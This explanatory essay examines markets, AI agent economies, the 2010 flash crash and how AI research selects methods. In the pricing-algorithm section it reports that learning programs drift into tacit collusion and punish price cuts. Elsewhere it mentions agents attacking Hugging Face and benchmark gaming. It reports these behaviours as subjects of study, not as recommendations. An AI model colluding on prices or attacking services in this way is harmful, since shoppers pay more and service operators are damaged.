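By one estimate, the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to count the same product in different places as different goods. With only a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities to choose, which would take the computer 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Calculating only the right prices and leaving people to trade at them was no easier, as far as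 anyone knew. Faster machines and better algorithms will have reduced the computing time since 2012, but they don't supply the weights or make the managers honest.

Markets don't solve the planner's problem either. One way to make it manageable is to split the economy into many small problems and ignore most of the connections between them. Shalizi points out that each of the small problem-solvers is then very much like a firm. He also cites Rob Axtell, who showed that people trading in pairs can approach stable prices in a time that grows only as the square of the number of goods. With a thousand times as many goods, this takes a million times as long, rather than 30 billion times, but the result depends on who happened to trade with whom first.

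The result also depends on who has money, because a market responds to what people can pay for. Shalizi objects that this makes the whims of the rich count for more than the needs of the poor, though he blames gross inequality rather than exchange itself. So when measuring a market's optimisation power in bits, the most natural way to rank outcomes is to weight each person's wishes by their wealth.

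Markets also depart from the ideal when fixed costs are high. An airline pays for fuel and a crew even if the plane is nearly empty, and a software company pays its programmers before it sells any copies. In such industries the usual proofs that markets are efficient don't hold, and monopolies are common. Computer chips are an extreme case, because an advanced factory costs billions of dollars before it produces anything.

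### A market that learns

A market can learn from experience even if nobody in it does. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proved this for a simple market in which people bet on whether an event will happen. A contract pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price can serve as a probability. The traders are Kelly bettors, so each bets the fraction of their wealth that makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run. If a trader believes the probability is *p* and the price is *q*, that fraction is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) when *p* is higher than *q*. When *p* is lower than *q*, the trader bets (*q* − *p*)/*q* of their wealth against the event.

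Suppose two bettors, Ann and Bob, have £50 each. Ann thinks the event has a 70% chance and Bob thinks 40%. Their bets match at a price of 55p, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. Ann stakes a third of her money, £16.67, and Bob stakes three elevenths of his, £13.64. If the event happens, Ann takes Bob's stake and has £63.64, or 64% of all the money. If it does not, she is left with £33.33.

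Ann's opinion now carries more weight. If they bet again on a similar event, the price will be 0.64 × 70% + 0.36 × 40%, or about 59%. If Ann had lost, it would have been 50%. Suppose they bet on ten such events and seven happen. Ann will then hold 86% of the money and the price will be 66%, although neither has changed their mind.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule and the replicator equation, with shares of wealth in place of shares of a population. Each win multiplies Ann's share by her probability divided by the market's, a factor of 70/55 in the first round.

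Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about the probability of an event. The event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was about two thirds. They score forecasts by log loss, a penalty that is larger the less probability a forecast gave to what happened. They proved that, even if an adversary picks the outcomes, the market's total penalty can exceed its best bettor's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that bettor's initial share of the wealth. For two bettors who start equally rich, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however many rounds they play.

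The guarantee is only relative to the market's own traders. If the true probability were 90%, Ann would end up with nearly all the money and the price would settle near 70%, because no trader believes the probability is higher. As with genes, selection acts only on variants that exist. The result also requires bets to settle promptly. A bet on a horse pays out within minutes, but investors in a chip factory may wait a decade to find out whether they were right, and in the meantime the wealth goes to whoever best guesses what other investors will pay.

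### Computing hardware

Of everything markets have produced, the computer chip is the most relevant to AI. According to Moore's law, which the engineer Gordon Moore proposed in 1965 and later revised, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The trend held because companies paid a growing number of people to sustain it.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that keeping chip density doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper explains that they calculated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of Intel, Samsung and more than two dozen other firms, then working out how many highly skilled workers that money could have hired at the average wage. Chip density grew at a steady 35% a year over the period, so each unit of research produced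 about one eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971. The estimate depends on which firms' spending is counted, but even the most conservative version gives a factor of 8.

Whether this means that ideas are "harder to find" is debatable. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat constant exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings a chip has about 32 million times as many transistors, and the next doubling adds another 32 million times the original number, so it is not surprising that each doubling takes more people. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns how to describe the finding. Either way, competition among dozens of firms kept research effort growing for more than four decades because customers kept paying for faster chips.

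Some of this was planned. Companies treated the next doubling as a target, the industry published shared roadmaps, and in the early 1960s the American military and space programme bought most of the first integrated circuits. But nobody was aiming at today's AI. Nvidia, now the main supplier of AI chips, began in 1993 by making graphics chips for video games. A game does the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once, and a neural network does much the same for many numbers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained their image-recognition network AlexNet on two gaming cards, and its success in a major competition persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. Millions of people who wanted better-looking games had paid for the hardware. Nvidia then deliberately pursued the AI market.

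Xinhua reports in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that the company took in $115.8 billion in the quarter it announced on 17 November, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for about 93% of this. Net income was $65.3 billion, or about 56% of revenue. In Hayek's account, a profit like that works in the same way as the rise in the price of tin. Rival chip designers, memory manufacturers and power companies can see that someone will pay a great deal for more of what they make, even if they have no opinion about AI.

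Investors can also withdraw money without agreeing on a reason. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

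Nvidia reported a record quarter during this fall in share prices. Share prices reflect guesses about profits years ahead, while revenue reflects orders already placed, so the two can move in opposite directions for some time. If investors stay pessimistic, it will become harder to raise money for new data centres, and AI development may slow without anyone deciding that it should. The slowdown would have little to do with concern about safety, and the same process will speed development up again when expected returns improve.

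### An economy of AI agents

Markets can also organise AI systems directly. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere, describes an artificial economy whose members are language models. Each agent gets a fixed bid, some money and a written prompt that determines when it offers to act and what it does. All the agents run on the same model, so they differ only in their prompts.

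At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted just before. Any reward for solving the task goes to the agent that takes the final step. An agent that does useful early work can still make money without receiving a reward, because others will pay to continue from the state it leaves, so no supervisor has to judge how much each agent contributed. For example, a planner that breaks a mathematical problem into manageable parts earns the bid of the agent that does the calculation.

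Every agent pays rent between tasks. If an agent's money falls below zero, it goes bankrupt and the system deletes it. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves. Other new agents are attempts to correct what bankrupt agents did wrong. Each new agent bids slightly more than the competitors it first meets, which guarantees it one chance to act.

The researchers restricted most of the agents on purpose, for example by giving each only one tool or a very short answer length. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a population built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, began at 15.9% correct. The headline comparison is between the population's best run, which reached 57.0%, and the 51.9% that the same model ordinarily scores when one unrestricted agent does the whole problem. The average run reached only 43.9%, below the single agent's score.

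The results on financial research are better. There the economy averaged 52.5%, against 45.0% for a single agent with every tool. The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered:

| Version of the economy (financial research) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| No auctions | 48.0% |
| No altered copies of rich agents | 33.5% |
| No corrected replacements for bankrupt agents | 26.0% |

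Removing the auctions reduced performance the least. Most of the improvement seems to come from selection, meaning the replacing and copying of agents, and relatively little from the bidding that makes the system look like a market. This differs somewhat from Hayek's account, which emphasises the role of prices.

One task was to improve how a standard image-recognition network runs on an AI chip. The score is the energy used multiplied by the time taken, so lower is better. The economy averaged 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent using the same model and 80.2 for a method specialists had designed for the purpose. On the hardest parts of the network, the economy repeatedly arrived at an arrangement that engineers already know to be efficient, though it wasn't in the instructions. This is a small example of a process without a central agent improving the technology that AI runs on.

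The researchers still chose the tasks, rewards and rent, and the results depend on these choices. On the mathematics problems, multiplying the rent by ten or changing the rewards lowered the average to between 39.0% and 41.8%. In an ordinary economy, the reward is whatever customers will pay, and no researcher can reset it after a bad run. The underlying model also did not learn, since only the prompts could change.

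### Are markets and companies already superintelligent?

Some writers think that powerful artificial minds have existed for centuries. Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are intelligent agents and that humans already share the planet with them. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig (2022), treats all three as inventions that process more information than a human mind can. In his account, they reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices, forms or bits, and find patterns in those inputs. People find these systems' decisions useful but often can't explain them. A stock market counts as an artificial intelligence on this definition, and Danzig remarks that we would not need markets if they were predictable.

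Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, similarly compare markets and bureaucracies to shoggoths, the shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that people in the AI world jokingly use to picture what lies behind a friendly chatbot. They argue that people have lived among such monsters since the industrial revolution. In a longer version of the essay, *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) writes that neither markets nor language models are "actually intelligent, or capable of making choices on their own behalf". In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that markets and bureaucracies have nothing that one could reasonably call intentions.

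Yudkowsky answers the comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, which accepts that companies far exceed any individual at work that people can divide among themselves. No single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player. Garry Kasparov also won a chess game against a huge team of people on the internet.

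Adding more people helps little with such tasks. Suppose the quality of people's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The best of 100 independent ideas will score about 150 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 177. Having a hundred times as many people adds about 27 points, and only if somebody can recognise the best idea. AISafety.info, an introductory website, similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

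The Arbital article lists further differences. A company can't think faster than the people in it or redesign their brains. It doesn't pursue profit single-mindedly, since an executive may prefer lower profits to the risk of prison. Rivals, governments and the public are about as clever as the company and can put pressure on its managers personally. Even the people in a tobacco company would object to a plan that killed everyone, including themselves.

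This reply is convincing for today's companies, but most of the differences depend on employees being human and would weaken in a company run entirely by AI systems. The reply is also less convincing for markets. The same article concedes that large companies' share prices are efficient, even when the companies do something stupid. Efficient here roughly means that people can't systematically predict the errors in the prices. In that narrow respect a market outperforms almost everyone in it, though it has no goals and can't decide to do anything.

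Farrell, Shalizi and Yudkowsky therefore agree more than they seem to about what a market is, but they disagree about whether experience with markets is a good guide to AI. Farrell thinks AI systems are no more likely to rise up against us than markets are. Later events have weakened that claim. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that making large models bigger would not turn them into agents, but developers have since built agents from such models that carry out long tasks, including the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face. Danzig's version, which holds up better, is that the most immediate danger lies in how markets and bureaucracies will use machine intelligence. People took centuries to develop ways of controlling those institutions, and AI will leave much less time.

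### The flash crash

Markets can do harm quickly when computers trade in them. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5% or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

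At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This rule would normally have been cautious, because the program would slow down when few others were trading. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

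This back-and-forth trading counted as volume, so the selling program sped up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes while the price was collapsing. Other buyers withdrew until standing offers to buy fell below 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied and then began to rise.

By then the disturbance had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving strangely, which left few real offers in the market. As a result, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their values shortly before. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

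Neither the investment company nor the high-frequency traders wanted a crash, and each program did roughly what its owners had designed it to do. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders did not cause the fall and did not change their usual behaviour during it, though that behaviour made it worse. One London trader, Navinder Sarao, did intend part of the disturbance. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, to mislead other traders about demand, and American prosecutors said that his orders contributed to the crash. But he wanted to profit from small price movements and had no plan to make a large company's shares sell for a cent.

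The five-second pause worked because somebody had installed it in advance. No human trader could have understood the problem and intervened in the 14 seconds when trading was fastest. The pause also worked because it applied to one exchange, whose operator had the authority to stop all trading there.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Software can also cause harm so gradually that nobody notices. Competition normally keeps prices down because a shop that undercuts its rivals gains customers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would compete in this way. In the main experiment, two programs sold similar products and repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each could see only the two prices from the previous round.

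The programs used Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given the pair of previous prices. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs, so the table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. At first a program mostly picked prices at random and corrected its estimates according to the profit it made. Over time it increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages.

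They learned to charge high prices anyway. On a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly, they typically achieved between 70% and 90%. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both gradually went back up. The programs had in effect learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels enforce their agreements. The figure fell from about 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four, still well above the competitive level.

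Learning this took about 850,000 rounds in a typical case. A shop that changed its prices once a minute would need more than 19 months, and one that changed them daily would need over 2,300 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a critical analysis in *Management Science*, therefore argues that Q-learning finds collusive prices only on timescales that are irrelevant to a real firm. It also objects that the experiments commit all the competitors to the same algorithm. These objections seriously weaken the case that Q-learning threatens shoppers, but they are less reassuring about pricing software in general, because a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it, and newer methods learn from far less experience.

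Evidence from real prices comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software that learns became widely available to the stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) did not know which stations had bought it, so they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures changed suddenly at about the same time: how often it changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to its rivals.

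Stations that adopted the software increased their profit margins by about 9% on average, but those with no competitor nearby saw no increase. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted, and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had switched, which fits the idea that the programs had to learn not to undercut each other.

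The adoption dates are inferences, and Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software. Stations that expect higher profits might also be more likely to buy it. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which is less likely to be responding to conditions on one street, to predict which of its stations would adopt. Prices might also have risen without the software learning to punish price cuts. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that prices can rise merely because one firm's software reacts faster than another's, since a rival that expects an instant response gains less from cutting its price. In either case, motorists pay more even though no manager proposed it to a competitor. Cartel law in the United States and the European Union is mainly directed at agreements between firms, so a competition authority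 may find it hard to identify an offence.

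## Scientific institutions: how the AI research field searches

A research field also tries many variants and keeps a few. Thousands of AI researchers choose their own problems, and nobody decides which solutions the others will use. Prices matter less than in a market, because published ideas are free to copy and researchers compete largely for recognition and jobs. This search has produced most of the methods behind modern AI, and several groups have tried to measure how fast it works.

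### How ideas survive

Suppose a doctoral student thinks a small change to a neural network will make it learn faster. Most such changes fail in the first experiment, and nobody else hears about them. If this one works, the student posts a paper on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before formal review, and submits it to a conference, where a few other researchers recommend accepting or rejecting it. Other groups download the code, try the change on their own models, and keep it if it helps. The paper may get the student a job, where they teach the method to new students. Funders put more money into the kind of work that succeeded.

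AI research meets all the conditions for natural selection. Researchers devise varied methods and pass them on through code and teaching, and some methods attract more users than others. But researchers, like firms, can think before they test, and they can combine ideas from fields that have been separate for decades.

Formal review is noisy. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Replication is a stricter test, though few people do it systematically. In 2021 Sharan Narang and other researchers at Google reimplemented dozens of published improvements to one popular type of network in a single codebase, and found that most made no meaningful difference.

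Selection can even favour careless work. In a 2016 simulation by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, laboratories that published more also trained more successors, who inherited their methods. Careless methods gave more positive results, so they spread and false findings multiplied, although none of the simulated scientists cheated. More replication slowed the decline in research quality but did not stop it. AI research has some protection, because a company about to spend millions of dollars training a model has good reason to check that an improvement is real.

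### The transformer

Narang's group tested the transformer, the type of network now used in nearly all large language models. It grew out of machine translation. In 2014, neural translation systems read a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a single list of numbers, from which a second network wrote the translation. This compression lost detail in long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio proposed giving the second network access to all the original words, each weighted by its relevance to the next word of the translation. This method became known as attention.

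Attention was at first an addition to networks that still read word by word. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, removed the rest of that machinery in *Attention Is All You Need*. In a transformer, each word has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update word *i*, the network compares its query with the key of every word *j*, and gives word *j* the weight

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*),

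where *d* is the length of the lists and the sum covers all the words. The weights add up to 1, and the result for word *i* is the weighted average of the values. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", a trained network can give "ball" a large weight when it updates "it".

The older networks had to finish one word before starting the next. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips, whose development the video game market had funded. The largest version took three and a half days to train on eight chips and beat the previous best result on a standard English-to-German translation test by more than two points.

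Other groups adopted the transformer quickly. In 2018 OpenAI built its first GPT model on it, and Google's BERT, also a transformer, set records on eleven language tasks. Google released both the code and the trained model, so anyone could adapt BERT without paying to train it. By 2020 transformers were competitive at recognising images, and DeepMind had adapted the design to predict the shapes of proteins in AlphaFold2, work that won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. By 2023 all eight of the transformer's inventors had left Google, most of them to found companies.

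The 2017 paper mentions plans to try images, audio and video, so the inventors foresaw some of this. But Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that nobody could have planned the whole route from translation to proteins. That route depended on a community of translation researchers who had worked on their own problem, by their own standards, for decades.

### How fast methods improve

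Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a saving, meaning how much less computation it takes to train a model to a given standard than it took a year earlier. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the saving from 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 standard tests. Many of the models had not taken the same tests, so the first step was to put all of them on one scale. Each model has a capability *C*, each test has a difficulty *D*, and the predicted score is

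score = 1/(1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *α* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores.

The second step separates better methods from bigger training runs. If *F* is the number of operations used in training, then

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures the benefit of extra computation, and *b* rises as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given result fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. A result that took 10²⁵ operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ the next.

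The estimate is fragile because *k* comes from only twelve models and appears in an exponent. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold saving, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold saving. Ho and colleagues report a full range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Other methods give different estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits a line to the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This estimate is for matching abilities that some model already has. Later models can be trained on the output of leading ones, so matching an ability takes less computation than reaching it first. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way.

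Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of publicly known training recipes and the best public text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. This excludes any gain from the transformer itself, which the 2019 recipe already used.

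Experiments on small models may also miss much of the progress. Davidson (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026) explains that many innovations help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In an invented example, a new design saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but is a fourfold improvement at 10²⁵. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations. They add that the main value of new designs may have been to make enormous training runs possible, since networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory as they grow.

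According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan holds that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. The published figures show that some of the gains came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical prediction error, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

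Measures of progress can disagree. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The models' improvement on capability tests has sped up much less, as 机器之心 also reports. Ranking by prediction error alone would also put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above its o3, though o3 scores higher on Anthropic's index (149 against 137).

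Kaplan's claim is easy to misread as saying that computers have stopped mattering. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because it pays for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that serves customers, but some of it finds the better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to

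(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (computation for experiments)⁰·⁴⁵.

Under this formula, doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46%, and doubling both inputs doubles it. The exponents are rough guesses, but researchers clearly can't find out which ideas work without running experiments.

The accounting can also credit computation with gains that came from ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* observes that keeping ever larger groups of chips fully busy takes a lot of ingenuity. If a company succeeds, outsiders see more computation and no algorithmic progress. Sixfold a year is a reasonable central guess for the saving, but how much of the credit goes to ideas rather than computation depends partly on how the two are defined.

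### What benchmarks reward

These estimates depend on benchmarks, as do many researchers' careers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. Lotfi and colleagues describe how American funders, especially the defence research agency DARPA, pushed AI towards such tests from the late 1980s. Researchers had argued for three decades about what intelligence was, and a shared test let them compare their programs without settling that question.

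The same paper quotes Benjamin Recht's comparison of machine learning to "a massively parallel genetic algorithm", in which researchers pursue goals where small steps bring steady gains and ignore other goals. A benchmark lets them make such gains until models reach its ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be suspicious. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores and switched to harder tests.

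Selection by score also rewards luck. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, random variation would put the highest score about two standard deviations above their true level on average.

Lotfi and colleagues are more concerned about the ideas that benchmarks eliminate. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. Some bones in the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. An idea can be exapted only if someone keeps working on it while it looks uncompetitive, and a field with one dominant standard of success has few places for such work. A new approach has to match the scores of established methods that have had years of tuning, tools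 and suitable hardware, often before anyone will fund the work it needs to catch up.

Neural networks are the best example. In the late 1990s and early 2000s a rival method, the support vector machine, did better on benchmarks, and most researchers moved to it. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a network with a form of memory, in 1997, but it attracted little attention for about a decade before it became standard in speech recognition. A few researchers kept working on neural networks, and from 2004 a Canadian research institute, CIFAR, funded some of them and gave them a reason to meet. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each number in a network should change, first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors.

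Lotfi and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that benchmarks have produced enormous success. They reply that this success relied on ideas that other people had kept working on through years of neglect. The second objection is that the theory can't be refuted, because nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. Lotfi and colleagues concede that these ideas can't be listed, but compare preserving ideas to protecting species without knowing which will prove useful.

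The reply to the second objection is weaker than the reply to the first. Every idea the paper names eventually succeeded, so the cases are evidence of delay rather than permanent loss. The translation researchers who developed the transformer were also devoted to benchmarks, and translation tests showed the value of both attention and the transformer. It seems to have helped that different communities used different tests. This supports one of the paper's proposals, that conferences should rank papers under several separate schemes, such as one for novelty and one for performance, and accept the best from each.

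The argument applies most strongly to safety research. Anyone can check which program won a game of Go because the rules are fixed before it starts, but no agreed rules settle whether a system is safe or fair, and mathematicians have proved that some reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. A field that rewards measurable gains will therefore tend to improve capabilities faster than safety, even if most of its members would prefer the opposite. Researchers have built safety benchmarks, but a high score is useful only if it predicts safe behaviour outside the test.

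### More papers than reviewers can judge

AI has made papers much easier to produce, but the people who judge them have no more time than before. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests.

Volume alone can make the selection worse. In an invented example, a conference receives 800 papers, of which 200 are good. Its reviewers accept 80% of the good papers and mistakenly accept 20% of the weak ones, which makes 160 good papers and 120 weak ones. If 800 more weak papers arrive and the reviewers remain equally careful, they accept 280 weak papers in total, and the share of accepted papers that are good falls from 57% to 36%. In practice, the reviewers will probably also tire and become less careful.

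On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv had already stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers that had not already been reviewed, begun requiring an established author to endorse each newcomer, and threatened one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small group of authors for a large number of bad papers.

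The cap is crude. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science enters the record, regardless of how much good science people are doing. The complaint is fair, since a careful researcher with three good results in a month has to wait. But limited reviewing time would delay papers even without a cap, and the careful researcher's papers would then wait behind spam.

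STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed both what it judges and how much it judges. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers also feared a sharp rise in submissions. STOC had received about 800 in each of the previous two years, while submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year.

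For STOC 2027, each author may appear on at most five submissions, under their own name. Every paper must be public, and authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. One author must record a 20 to 30 minute talk, in person, explaining the result and the ideas behind the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because the talk is poor, however good the proof is.

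That last rule is a notable change, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether its author can explain it. STOC now selects partly for human understanding, which used to come almost automatically with a correct proof. The conference is still large despite the limit on numbers, with 1,665 papers on its public list. STOC's rules also fit awkwardly with arXiv's. STOC requires authors to send every paper to arXiv before the deadline, but under arXiv's cap, someone with five papers and no co-authors would need three calendar months to do that.

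Nobody coordinated these responses. The STOC organisers describe theirs as experiments and intend to keep the rules that work, so the institutions that select research also change by trial and error.

### Planning inside the laboratories

The account so far fits a field in which anyone can read a paper and try the idea, but it fits the most expensive work less well. A large AI company decides which experiments to run, assigns people and chips to them, and forecasts the results, so it meets even a strict definition of an agent at least as well as other firms do. If a few such companies do most of the important research, the claim that nobody directs that research becomes doubtful.

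Much of their work is also no longer published, so other groups cannot replicate or improve the methods in it. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders can't see what happens inside AI companies, and proposes that companies disclose, among other things, how they divide up their computation.

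The concentration is incomplete, however. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computation, though their share may rise a good deal within a few years. Secrets also leak or get rediscovered. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its training method. In Ho and colleagues' data from late 2025, the ten best models came from several companies and differed by no more than about 0.2 units of capability, roughly four months of progress at the usual rate.

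AI research now looks more like an industry with a few large firms than a community of independent scholars or a single planned project. Each laboratory plans its own work and has to respond to what the others release, but none plans the whole field. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. At the end of that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next leading model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. Neither decision would be possible in evolution. A handful of companies could agree to slow down far more easily than thousands of independent researchers, but a company that waits alone leaves its competitors free to continue.

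## AI services that improve AI without a self-improving agent

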